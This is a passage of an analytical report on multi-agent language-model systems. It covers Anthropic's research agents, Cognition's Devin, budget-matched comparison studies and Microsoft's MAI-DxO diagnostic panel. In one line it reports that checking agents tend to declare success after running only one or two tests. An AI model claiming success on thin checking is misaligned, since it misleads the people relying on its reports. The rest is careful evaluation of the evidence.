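Users complained that agents missed obvious information, but the engineers could not tell whether the agents had searched badly, picked poor sources or run into broken tools. Tracing runs in the live product let them diagnose such failures and fix them systematically, although Anthropic does not report how common each cause was. The company also monitors the agents' patterns of decisions and interactions, but not the contents of conversations, to protect privacy. These patterns could reveal a subagent that keeps calling a broken tool, but would be much less likely to reveal one that misread a date,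 as the intake agent did in the skylight claim.

### What a citation lets a reader trace

A citation connects a claim to a page. If the refusal sent to the homeowner had cited the policy schedule for the statement that cover began on 3 April, the homeowner could have opened the schedule, seen 03/04/2026 and spotted the mistake without access to the agents' logs.

These citations don't prove where a claim came from, however, because the citation agent adds them after the report is written. It can find a page that supports a sentence even if the sentence came from somewhere else. The citations also don't explain why a subagent chose a page. When Anthropic's early agents relied on content farms, an accurate citation could point to a poor source without showing that the agent had passed over a better one.

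Omissions are even harder to detect. Suppose a company's annual filing names a director and adds that she will leave next month, but the subagent returns only her name. The lead agent puts her on the list, and the citation agent finds her name in the filing. The citation is correct, but the reader has no warning that the list will soon be out of date. If the subagent misses a director altogether, the report contains no sentence about that person, so there is no citation to check.

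This loss of information results from the design. Anthropic describes search as compression, in which subagents reduce a large body of material to the parts that matter. The later guide gives an example from customer support, where one agent reads more than 2,000 tokens of order history and passes on 50 to 100, leaving out at least 95% of the text. If a customer's device fails because of an accessory in an earlier order, the summary that reaches the main agent may not mention the accessory.

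Anthropic's partial remedy is to have subagents save their full output as files and send the lead agent only a reference. The lead agent then doesn't have to restate the findings, and an investigator can compare the subagent's output with the final report. The file still contains only what the subagent wrote down. To find out what it left out, the investigator would also need the pages it read, preferably as copies saved at the time, since web pages change.

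### Cognition's objection

In the same week of June 2025, Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published the essay *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. Its first principle, as *Context Engineering* (2025) quotes it, is to "share full agent traces, not just individual messages". The second is that actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions lead to bad results.

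*Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), an account of a session with Yan, illustrates the problem with his example of two subagents building a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One subagent builds the background and might produce scenery that looks like a Mario game. The other builds the bird and might produce one from some other game. Giving both subagents the full history of the project would help, but not enough, because neither can see what the other is deciding while they work in parallel.

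He prefers agents that work in sequence, each with access to everything the previous ones saw and did, but on long tasks this history outgrows the context window. Cognition trained a separate model to condense it, which brings back some of the risk of losing details that working in sequence was meant to avoid.

The two companies disagreed less than the title of Yan's essay suggests. Anthropic wrote that multi-agent systems were a poor fit for work in which all agents need the same context, and that most coding has fewer truly parallel tasks than research. Yan considered it practical to use subagents that only read files and report back. Anthropic's research subagents do much the same with web pages, and agents that only read cannot write incompatible code.

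Subagents can still return incompatible findings, and *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* warns that the main agent may have to settle the contradiction without the full context. In the board-member query, one subagent might take its names from last year's filings and another from current company websites. Both lists could be accurate, but the combined list would mix two dates. The lead agent could prevent this by specifying the date in its brief, but only if it anticipated the problem. Yan's objection therefore applies to research too, but less strongly than to coding.

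### How both positions have changed

Anthropic has become more cautious about multi-agent systems. Its later guide, published after the release of Claude Opus 4.5, reports that some teams spent months building elaborate ones, then found that a better prompt for a single agent worked just as well. It also reports that a team of agents uses 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. Anthropic now advises developers to start with one agent and add others only for parallel tasks, for specialised tools or instructions, or when irrelevant material crowds the context.

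In the guide, Anthropic also advises against dividing software work by job title, as ChatDev and MetaGPT do. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work. Anthropic recommends dividing work by the information each task requires, so that the agent that writes a feature also writes its tests. It makes an exception for a separate agent that checks the finished product against clear criteria, but warns that such agents tend to declare success after running one or two tests.

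Cognition has moved towards multi-agent systems. Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026) announced that one Devin can divide a large task among others, each on its own virtual machine. The coordinating Devin resolves conflicts and can read the full record of the others' work, which partly satisfies Yan's first principle. In April 2026, Cognition (2026) acknowledged that the field had changed since Yan's essay. According to Cognition, the systems that now work are those in which extra agents "contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded", meaning that only one agent at a time changes the code. The managed Devins fit this rule only loosely, because they edit code in parallel, though on separate pieces of the task.

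One of Cognition's successful designs departs from the principle of sharing everything. According to ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), which summarises Yan's follow-up essay, a reviewing agent starts with none of the coding agent's history and looks only at the changes to the code. It finds an average of two bugs per set of changes, about 58% of them severe. Cognition says this works because models reason less well over long contexts, and because a reviewer without the original instructions may question a mistake that the user asked for. The coding agent, which still has the history, then filters out reports that conflict with the user's wishes.

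These figures don't include a false alarm rate or a comparison with a reviewer that sees the history, so they don't establish how much starting without the history helps. The design also depends on the reviewer being able to read the code directly, whereas the reviewing agent in the skylight claim never saw the policy schedule.

Cognition had less success with a small, fast model that could consult a stronger one. ZenML reports that the small model was poor at judging when to ask for help and what to ask. According to the Latent Space podcast with Yan, *The Age of Async Agents*, the company also let Devins message one another freely, which produced chaos. In everyday use, it still relies on one Devin that assigns tasks to others working in isolation, an arrangement close to Anthropic's.

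Cognition says it has not yet solved the problem of how a subagent can report a discovery that should change what the others are doing, though it expects better-trained models to help. In Anthropic's system, as the company described it in 2025, a subagent that noticed the ambiguity in "research the semiconductor shortage" could not have warned the other two, and the lead agent could not have corrected them until the whole batch had finished.

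## Five architectures compared on equal budgets

Anthropic's figures for its Research system do not separate the benefit of coordination from the benefit of extra tokens. Researchers at Google and MIT tried to separate them in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, first released in December 2025. They gave single agents and four kinds of team the same models, tools and task prompts, and tried to match their computing budgets, so that any difference in the results would come from how the agents were arranged. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) published a revised version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

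The revised study covers 260 configurations, each combining a model, an arrangement of agents and a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method). The models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and range from the small GPT-5 nano to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The six benchmarks cover financial analysis, planning in Minecraft, web research, office tasks, software repair and command-line work.

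### Who may write to whom

The centralized architecture has an orchestrator and three workers, much as in Anthropic's system, and the decentralized one is a debate among three peers. The hybrid architecture has an orchestrator but also allows some messages between workers. In the independent architecture, three agents attempt the task without communicating, and an aggregator joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.

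| Architecture | Who may write to whom | Turns per task | Overhead | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Nobody | 7.2 | 0% | 46.6% |
| Independent | Each agent to the aggregator | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% |
| Decentralized | Every agent to every other | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% |
| Centralized | Orchestrator and workers | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | Orchestrator and workers, with some messages between workers | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% |

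Kim and colleagues describe the overhead as a count of messages between agents, but the percentages match the increase in turns, or steps of reasoning and response. Centralized teams took 27.7 turns compared with 7.2 for single agents, an increase of 285%. Averaged over all the tasks, decentralized teams solved 1.1 percentage points more than single agents with 3.6 times as many turns, and the other three kinds of team solved fewer than single agents.

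### How equal the budgets were

Kim and colleagues report that every architecture averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, and that they matched the maximum number of steps by giving the single agent more rounds. Other numbers in the paper do not fit these claims. The appendix limits a single agent to 10 steps, but three centralized workers with 3 steps each per round could take 45 steps over the maximum of 5 rounds. Single agents and centralized teams solved almost the same share of tasks, but single agents solved about 3.1 times as many per token, which implies that the centralized teams used roughly three times as many tokens.

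If the teams did have larger budgets, their losses are stronger evidence than their gains, because a gain may come from the extra resources rather than from coordination. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proposes a rule for such cases. A gain counts as evidence for coordination only if the single-agent baseline used at least as much of the resource in question, such as tokens. A baseline that did at least as well as the team while using no more of that resource is enough to rule a gain out.

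### From +80.8% to −70.0%

The average hides large differences between benchmarks, so the table below shows the best and worst of the four teams on each. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the percentage changes in the paper.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | 63.1%, centralized | about 55%, independent |
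| Sequential planning (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | 34.6%, hybrid | 17.0%, independent |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | 34.7%, decentralized | about 21%, independent |
| Office tasks (WorkBench) | 62.9% | 66.4%, decentralized | about 56%, independent |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | 51.1%, hybrid | 44.4%, independent |
| Command line (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | 35.0%, independent | 27.8%, centralized |

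The study's largest relative gain was 80.8%, in financial analysis, where success rose from 0.349 to 0.631 with a centralized team. The largest relative loss was 70.0%, in planning, where success fell from 0.568 to 0.170 with independent agents.

A trace from the financial benchmark suggests why. A single agent searched for merger news, then company filings, then one source after another for five more turns without covering enough material. In a centralized team, one agent covered news and regulation, another covered filings, and a third covered the effects on the company's operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. These tasks hardly depend on one another. But independent agents also improved by 57% on this benchmark without exchanging any messages. About 20 of the 28 percentage points that the centralized team gained therefore did not require an orchestrator, and may come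 only from extra searching.

In PlanCraft, an agent has to make an object from the materials it holds. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite to the crafting grid and crafted the wall in three turns. A centralized team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Only the crafting job was necessary, because looking up a recipe is instantaneous and every agent can see the inventory. The other two agents used tokens on messages.

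This accounts for the centralized teams' loss of 50.3%, but not for the independent agents' loss of 70.0%, since those agents do not write to one another. A likelier cause of their loss is the aggregator, which joined three plans without checking which of them worked. Most of the skylight claim resembles PlanCraft, because the payment depends on the cover, which depends on the date.

### The 45% threshold

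Kim and colleagues fitted a regression, an equation that predicts the success rate from properties of the model, the task and the team. In this equation, adding agents helps when a single agent does badly and hurts when it does well. The coefficient is 0.040 for the number of agents (on a logarithmic scale) and −0.236 for that number multiplied by the single agent's success rate. The two effects cancel when the single agent's success rate is 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17 in the equation's standardised units, or about 45%.

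The threshold correctly predicted whether the best of the four teams would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, which covered software repair and command-line work. This is limited evidence, because each configuration had only 20 tasks, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, and the best of four noisy scores will often beat a single noisy score by luck. The single agent scored below 45% in nine of the 16 combinations. In three of those nine, the four teams averaged lower scores than the single agent, so a designer who had to choose a team in advance could easily have chosen badly.

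The statistical support is weak too. The coefficient of 0.040 is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.487), and the coefficient of −0.236 is no longer significant once the analysis allows for results from the same benchmark being similar (p = 0.105). The finding that Kim and colleagues call their most robust is based on another coefficient, for the single agent's success rate alone. It shows that teams tend to do well on the same tasks as single agents, which is not evidence that extra agents stop helping at some point.

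Six benchmarks are also too few to separate the effect of the threshold from the effect of task structure. PlanCraft has a high single-agent score and steps that must be done in order, while Finance Agent has a low score and parts that agents can work on separately. In the journal version, Kim and colleagues reasonably call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

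The full equation has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, so it accounts for about 37% of the variation in success among configurations left out of the fitting. A simpler equation with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination add very little. An earlier version of *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, with 180 configurations on four benchmarks, reported an R² of 0.513. The equation correctly predicts the best architecture for 87% of held-out configurations. But for three newer models doing web research, it wrongly predicted each time that the hybrid team would do best.

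Developers have since replaced the study's main models. If the 45% threshold holds, better models should leave fewer tasks where a team helps, because a single agent should score above 45% on more of them. But Gemini 3.0 Pro, one of the three newer models, still scored higher in a decentralized team (50%) than alone (36%).

### Two measures of error amplification

The study's most quoted figures are error amplification of 17.2 times for independent agents and 4.4 times for centralized teams. VentureBeat reported them with lead author Yubin Kim's explanation that a centralized team has a checkpoint that intercepts errors before they reach the final output. Single agents failed 53.4% of the tasks, so even a team that failed every task would have failed only 1.9 times as often. The 17.2 figure therefore cannot mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often as a single agent.

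The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 come from a measure that uses the tokens in the traces to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. Each architecture has one value for all six benchmarks, with 7.8 for decentralized teams and 5.1 for hybrid teams. The measure is hard to interpret because independent agents have the highest value, even though they have nothing to coordinate and the paper's own count of error types lists no coordination failures for them.

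The task-level measure is a plain ratio of error rates:

(1 − team's success rate) / (1 − single agent's success rate)

A value above 1 means that the team fails more often. Kim and colleagues put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. For the two extreme results, it is:

- Financial analysis, centralized: (1 − 0.631) / (1 − 0.349) = 0.369 / 0.651 = 0.57
- Planning, independent: (1 − 0.170) / (1 − 0.568) = 0.830 / 0.432 = 1.92

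The best team therefore failed a little over half as often as a single agent, and the worst failed nearly twice as often. In financial analysis, even the independent agents failed about 0.7 times as often as a single agent, despite their trace-level value of 17.2.

The rates of particular errors support Kim's explanation better. Centralized teams left out an established fact at a rate of 8.3%, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for the baseline, and contradicted themselves at 9.1%, compared with 12.3% to 18.7%. Independent agents showed no such improvement. Hybrid teams had the most coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, at 12.4%.

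### One agent with all the evidence

Later studies controlled the budget more tightly. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, limited thinking tokens, the tokens a model writes while reasoning before it answers. Agents in a team had to share the same allowance that a single agent had to itself. The questions required linking several facts, and the agents had no tools.

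Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect single agents to win. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that a team produces from C. A theorem called the data processing inequality then states that

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Messages can lose information about the answer, but cannot add any that C lacked. A single agent with C could also write the same messages itself and answer from them, so the best possible single agent does at least as well as the best possible team. Real models use long texts imperfectly, however, and a team may lose less information in its messages than a single agent loses by reading badly.

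With 1,000 thinking tokens, single agents answered 41.8% of the questions correctly on average, while debate, the best of the five team designs, answered 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the scores were almost equal, at 42.6% for single agents and 42.3% for a team with specialised roles. With only 100 tokens, some teams did better than single agents, but that is too few tokens for useful reasoning.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a team of agents working in sequence sometimes lost the correct answer in a handoff. On 23 questions that the single agent got right, the team had the correct answer somewhere in its reasoning but left it out of its final reply. The limits were not exact, and the single agent wrote only about half as much visible reasoning as the team, which makes its results more impressive.

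Tran and Kiela then damaged the text the model had to read, to test the exception their theory allows. The single agent stayed ahead when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but the team working in sequence was clearly better at 70%. Deleting text or adding irrelevant sentences did not give the team a clear lead. Long files alone may therefore be a weaker reason to use a team than files full of misleading material, though this test used only one model and one set of questions.

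### Voting as a cheaper rival

A single model can also use a larger budget by answering the same question several times and taking the majority answer. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared this method, using five answers per question, with six programs that design agent teams automatically. Voting usually did as well or better, often at less than a tenth of the cost.

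The main exception was HLE-Maths, a set of graduate-level mathematics problems. With GPT-5, voting solved 33.9% of them for $116. One automatically designed system solved 38.2% for $1,288, but another solved 37.6% for $147, a good return on an extra $31.

Many of the teams behaved much like a vote anyway. In a system called DyLAN, agents running on GPT-5 all agreed from the start in over 90% of cases. Jwalapuram and colleagues also used DyLAN to test whether job titles matter. On difficult science questions, agents with expert roles such as "theoretical physicist" scored 53.4%, while agents that were all plain assistants scored 54.4%. This test of titles is more direct than the ChatDev and MetaGPT tests, and it found no benefit.

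Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses results from a study by Choi and colleagues to show that the choice of baseline can make a loss look like a gain. A single model answering once was correct 67.0% of the time on average, and a debate among five agents was correct 71.5% of the time. But a majority vote on the five agents' first answers, before the debate, was correct 74.7% of the time. The debate required more model calls than the vote and was about 3 points less accurate, perhaps because some agents gave up correct answers to agree with their peers.

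A fair vote also needs more answers than the team has agents. If K agents debate for T rounds and read one another's latest messages, the debate uses as many tokens as

KT + (T − 1) × K(K − 1) × r

single attempts, where r is the share of an attempt's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. If r is one half, three agents debating for three rounds use as many tokens as 9 + 6 = 15 attempts.

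In an audit of nine studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single attempt. In 53 of them, the team did not beat a vote or another form of repeated sampling. Against such baselines or with matched budgets, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average. The audit includes the studies by Kim, Tran and Jwalapuram, so it partly summarizes the same evidence.

### A team that serves customers

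Yang and Shi (2026) tested the 45% threshold on customer service in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*. Their benchmark simulates conversations about flights, shop orders and phone faults. They compared a single agent with a centralized team. In the team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, only a second agent could read and change the database, and a third advised on company policy. The team could write up to four times as many tokens as the single agent did in one of its longer conversations.

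The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and type of service that passed the basic technical checks, and tied in the other. In the main analysis, it scored 28 percentage points lower on average. It also scored 13 and 22 points lower in the two combinations where the single agent's success rate was clearly below 45%, the range in which the threshold predicts a gain. With no limit on tokens, the team at best matched the single agent, and used 5.5 times as many tokens to do so.

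However, this team had a serious defect because only the database agent had the descriptions of the database tools. The orchestrator gave orders without information about what the tools were or what inputs they needed. Only 25% of its orders to change the database went through exactly as written, and 13% named a tool that did not exist. The supervisor in the AppWorld run had a similar problem when it lacked the format of a username.

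Giving the orchestrator the descriptions raised the share of orders carried out as written to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the main test. Their results show how much a poor division of information can hurt a team's performance, but are weaker evidence against well-designed teams. The results also depended on the simulated customer, since the combination that had tied showed a 10-point gain for the team when a different model played that part.

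This team did not measurably reduce wrongful changes to the database, even with an agent devoted to policy. In high-stakes work, a company might accept a lower success rate in exchange for fewer harmful changes. Many of the team's other failures came from running out of tokens or taking no action.

### What remains in favour of several agents

In these studies, much of the apparent advantage of teams disappears when the single agent has a comparable budget. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* similarly reports that leading coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share the work.

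According to Kim and colleagues, a team helps most when a single agent is weak, whereas Jwalapuram and colleagues found that a model must be fairly strong before a team helps at all. The best evidence from Jwalapuram and colleagues comes from a team they designed by hand for 588 problems about share trading. Each problem contains tables of prices and a list of trades, and the task is to find which investor could have reached a profit target first or last. One agent turned the question into a structured form, a second extracted the relevant trades and prices, and a third did the calculations using only those extracts. An ordinary program ran these steps for every investor in parallel and picked the answer.

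With GPT-5, this team solved 96.5% of the problems for $555, while voting solved 57.0% for $478. With the older GPT-4o, the team solved 22.6% and voting solved 22.1%. Both results go against the 45% threshold, since the model above it gained 39.5 percentage points and the model below it gained 0.5.

Jwalapuram and colleagues designed problems that suit a team, then built the team around those problems. They did not give the same task breakdown and program to an agent working alone, so the gain may owe more to those than to having several agents. Even so, the result shows how much a good division of work can achieve. It also fits Kim and colleagues' results on financial tasks, where agents could work on separate sources without waiting for one another.

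Teams also make sense when no single agent can see all the evidence, because it exceeds one context window or belongs to different organisations. The argument from the data processing inequality does not apply in these cases, since it compares a team with an agent that sees everything. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that communication can add information only if the agents hold different evidence, but his experiment shows that holding different evidence is not enough. Agents that debated separate pieces of evidence scored worse than random guessing among four answers.

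Besides accuracy and cost, another reason to divide work is that it can make an answer easier to check. In the hand-designed team, a person could compare an extracted share price with the original table and then check the calculation that used it. A majority vote produces several separate chains of reasoning, with no agreed intermediate result to check.

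## MAI-DxO: a panel of roles for medical diagnosis

Doctors often discuss a difficult case with colleagues, partly so that somebody will object if the group settles on a diagnosis too early. Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO, imitates such a discussion with a language model. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) described the system and its first results. A study with newer models appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026, accompanied by Microsoft AI's announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

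### One model, five parts

The panel has five roles. Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases and revises their probabilities after each finding. Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests per round that would best distinguish between the leading candidates. Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the most likely diagnosis and proposes tests that could rule it out. Dr. Stewardship suggests cheaper equivalent tests and can veto expensive ones that would reveal little. Dr. Checklist silently checks that test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

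After a discussion that Nori and colleagues call a "Chain of Debate", the panel agrees on one of three actions. It can ask up to five questions, order up to three tests, or commit to a diagnosis if its certainty is above a threshold. It then discusses the case again using any new answers.

A single language model plays all five roles, although news reports such as IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) describe them as several cooperating agents. In the full transcript that Nori and colleagues published, remarks from different roles appear together in one message, and there is no sign that Dr. Challenger has evidence or memory that the other roles lack. The roles are therefore closer to five parts of one agent's instructions than to five agents.

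Two optional features do involve separate work. A budget tracker, run as a separate call to a language model, estimates the cost of tests before the panel orders them, so the panel can cancel some. In the "ensemble" version, several panels work on the same case independently, and another panel chooses the final diagnosis.

### Questions, tests and costs

Nori and colleagues tested the system on 304 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The journal selects cases that are difficult and instructive. The panel starts with a summary of each case in two or three sentences and has to request any further information.

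A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the complete case file, including the diagnosis. It provides findings only in reply to specific requests and does not answer vague ones. If the panel orders a test that the patient never had, the gatekeeper generates a result that fits the rest of the case, without marking it as invented. In early trials it replied "Not Available" instead, which revealed that the request differed from what the real doctors had done. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies and flagged eight as possibly inappropriate, but after discussion found that none had leaked the diagnosis.

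A third model scores the final diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, meaning that the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. The judge ran on OpenAI's o3, as did the panel in the main tests, so the two might overlook the same things. But physicians also graded 112 of the diagnoses and disagreed with the judge on only five, four of which they thought it had marked too strictly.

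The cost of a case is $300 per visit plus the price of the tests. Consecutive questions count as one visit, which ends when the panel orders a test. Software matches each test to a standard billing code and looks up the price in a large American health system's 2023 list. The cost of running the model, about 15 cents per case, is too small to matter. The total leaves out discomfort, waiting time and the risk of procedures such as biopsies.

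### A case from start to finish

Nori and colleagues ran MAI-DxO on one case on the day the journal published it, so the article could not have been in the model's training data. The patient, a 63-year-old woman, was short of breath and had swelling. Scans showed thickened tissue behind the abdominal organs, in the chest, and around the heart and blood vessels.

The panel asked 15 questions in three rounds, at a total cost of $300. The answers included two months of thirst and frequent urination, and an MRI scan showing thickened tissue around both kidneys and the aorta. The panel then ranked three possible diagnoses. IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder that causes swelling and scarring in organs, came first. Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder in which certain immune cells build up in the tissues, came second, and lymphoma came third.

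The panel ordered a blood test for IgG4, which it called decisive, and some cheap general blood tests. Dr. Challenger said that signs of disease in the bones could favour Erdheim-Chester disease, but that the IgG4 test was quicker and cheaper. Dr. Stewardship approved the order. The IgG4 level was normal, and the panel moved Erdheim-Chester to the top of its list of possible diagnoses. It then ordered a biopsy of the thickened tissue, X-rays of the leg bones and a test for a mutation in the BRAF gene, and all three results supported that diagnosis. An automatic prompt asked whether the panel was sure and suggested considering further tests. The panel repeated its diagnosis, which was correct.

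A clinician could check much of this, because the transcript gives every question, test and result in order. It shows that the ranking changed after the IgG4 result, so a doctor who thought one normal blood test was too little evidence to rank the leading diagnosis lower could object at that point. The doctor could also confirm that the panel had biopsy findings before it committed to a diagnosis.

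The reasoning is harder to check. The three rounds of questions come without any discussion, so a reader can't tell which role proposed each question or why. Dr. Hypothesis is supposed to keep probabilities, but the transcript contains only a ranking, so the top diagnosis could have a probability of 90% or 40%. The final message names one disease and no runner-up. The remarks that do appear may not be the real reasons for the model's choices. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) presents auditability as an advantage of the design, but in this case a reader can audit the order of events fairly well and can't audit the debate.

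It is also unclear whether the roles debated. Dr. Challenger mentioned the correct disease before the IgG4 test, but it was already second on the list, and Dr. Challenger ended by endorsing the plan for reasons of speed and cost, which are Dr. Stewardship's job. No role opposed anything in either round of tests.

Labels in the published transcript also show that the gatekeeper invented 12 of its 21 answers, including the IgG4 level, the biopsy findings and the X-rays. The panel did not receive these labels. The BRAF result came from the real case file and strongly supports the diagnosis. But the gatekeeper had access to the correct diagnosis, and the results it invented fitted that diagnosis neatly. A real laboratory might have returned an inconclusive biopsy.

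### What the physicians were up against

In the 2026 study, MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the 304 journal cases correctly, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

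Allowing references fixed an obvious weakness of the 2025 test. Nori and colleagues had barred the 21 American and British physicians in that test from using search engines, language models or any other online source, because the journal's answers are on the internet. The physicians had a median of 12 years' experience and spent just under 12 minutes on a case. They got 20% right, and the best of them got 41%.

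In both studies the physicians were generalists who worked alone, whereas hospitals normally refer patients like these to specialists or a team. The gap of 47 percentage points is therefore between MAI-DxO and a family doctor or general internist without colleagues, which may still be the relevant comparison in a remote clinic.

Every patient in the journal cases was seriously ill, so the 2025 test could not measure how often the system would wrongly diagnose a healthy person with a disease. Such errors matter outside a hospital's hardest cases, since most people with a cough don't have a rare disorder. The 325 emergency cases are closer to ordinary practice, but they are also simulations made from old records. EconoTimes notes that the simulations do not establish the quality of treatment or what would happen to patients. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in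 Boston, in which patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians.

### The same model without the panel

The comparison with physicians measures the model and the panel together. 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese technology column that draws on the researchers' manuscript, gives separate figures for GPT-5 with and without the panel on the journal cases:

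| | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with references | about 36% | $4,725 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| GPT-5 with the panel | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| A version of the panel with a budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |

GPT-5 alone was about 43 points ahead of the physicians. The panel added 4.3 points, or 13 of 304 cases. IT之家 likewise attributes much of the system's ability to the underlying model. Begeek's *DxO : l’IA de Microsoft affiche des résultats prometteurs pour le diagnostic médical* (2026) reports that the panel's benefits were limited on the emergency cases.

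The panel had a larger effect on cost, which fell by 35% with GPT-5. When given a budget, the system cost less than half as much as the physicians and was still slightly more accurate than GPT-5 alone.

Nori and colleagues found much the same in 2025. With o3, the panel raised accuracy from 78.6% to 81.9% and cut costs by 40%. The accuracy gain amounted to ten cases and was not statistically significant. Weaker models improved more, and the average gain across models was 11 percentage points.

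Two cases suggest how the panel helps. One patient kept falling, bruised easily and had bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 alone concentrated on nerve disease and gave a vague explanation that combined several factors. The panel connected the gums and teeth with the patient's stomach surgery and lack of fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy. In the other case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. The panel asked about this before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis at a cost of $795. Working alone, o3 investigated an antibiotic reaction, ordered brain scans and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431.

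These examples do not show that discussion made the difference. In the 2025 tests, the model working alone received only a short prompt that explained how to ask questions and order tests, with an instruction to gather enough information. The panel was also instructed to list alternatives, look for contrary evidence and save money. A single agent given those instructions as a checklist might have done as well as the panel. In the mathematics experiment by Cemri and colleagues, a better prompt did at least as well as three specialists.

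Nori and colleagues also don't report results for a panel without Dr. Challenger, so readers can't separate that role's contribution from the others'. They do call for "careful end-to-end agent optimization" in healthcare, citing *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues, 2025). Testing the whole system makes sense for a hospital deciding whether to use it, but a designer who wants to know whether Dr. Challenger's objections help also has to rerun the cases without them.

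### Agreement as a warning sign

A debate protects a patient only if the participants can disagree and the group can act on the disagreement. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide for organisations that control all their own agents, describes two ways this can fail. In conformity bias, agents reinforce one another's errors instead of judging independently, producing a false consensus. In monoculture collapse, agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs.

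A majority vote helps much less when agents share mistakes. Suppose five agents each diagnose 80 cases in 100 correctly and make their mistakes independently. A majority of them will be right in about 94 cases. If 15 cases in 100 instead mislead all five, and only their remaining mistakes are independent, each agent is still right in 80 cases, but the majority is right in only about 85. An observer who sees five matching answers cannot tell which situation applies.

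MAI-DxO is exposed to both problems. If the model has never learned to connect a symptom with a disease, it cannot make that connection when it plays Dr. Challenger either. And since all the roles work from the same text, the model raises an objection just after writing its reasons for the opposite view.

The best evidence in Dr. Challenger's favour comes from cases that Nori and colleagues read by hand because the panel and o3 alone had disagreed. The panel often looked for contrary evidence and changed direction, while o3 alone tended to hold on to its first impression. But the readers had designed the system themselves, and the example they describe in detail is a success. A discussion can also talk a group out of a correct diagnosis. For GPT-5, the accuracy figures give only the net result:

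cases only the panel got right − cases only GPT-5 alone got right = 13

The panel could have gained 13 correct diagnoses and lost none, or gained 40 and lost 27. In the second case, some of the losses might come from random variation between runs and some from the debate. A hospital would want to know what caused them, because those 27 patients would have been better off without the panel.

Other research gives reason to worry about this. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) cites work by Wynn and colleagues in which pressure to agree during a debate suppressed correct minority views. In the study by Choi and colleagues, a vote before the debate was more accurate than the debate's outcome.

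In their own experiment, published in May 2026, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tested five ways of coordinating agents, including one that aligned them on a consensus. Claude Opus 4.6 forecast the outcomes of 100 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. Every arrangement used this model with the same tools, prompt template and output limit per call. Web search was off, so no arrangement could win by finding more information. The total amount of computing did vary between arrangements.

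They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and the score has three components:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

Calibration error is high when, for example, events forecast at 90% happen only 60% of the time. Discrimination measures how well forecasts separate events that happen from those that do not, and uncertainty depends only on the questions. Distinguishing calibration from discrimination would be useful for a medical panel, since agents that persuade one another could become more confident without getting better at telling two diseases apart.

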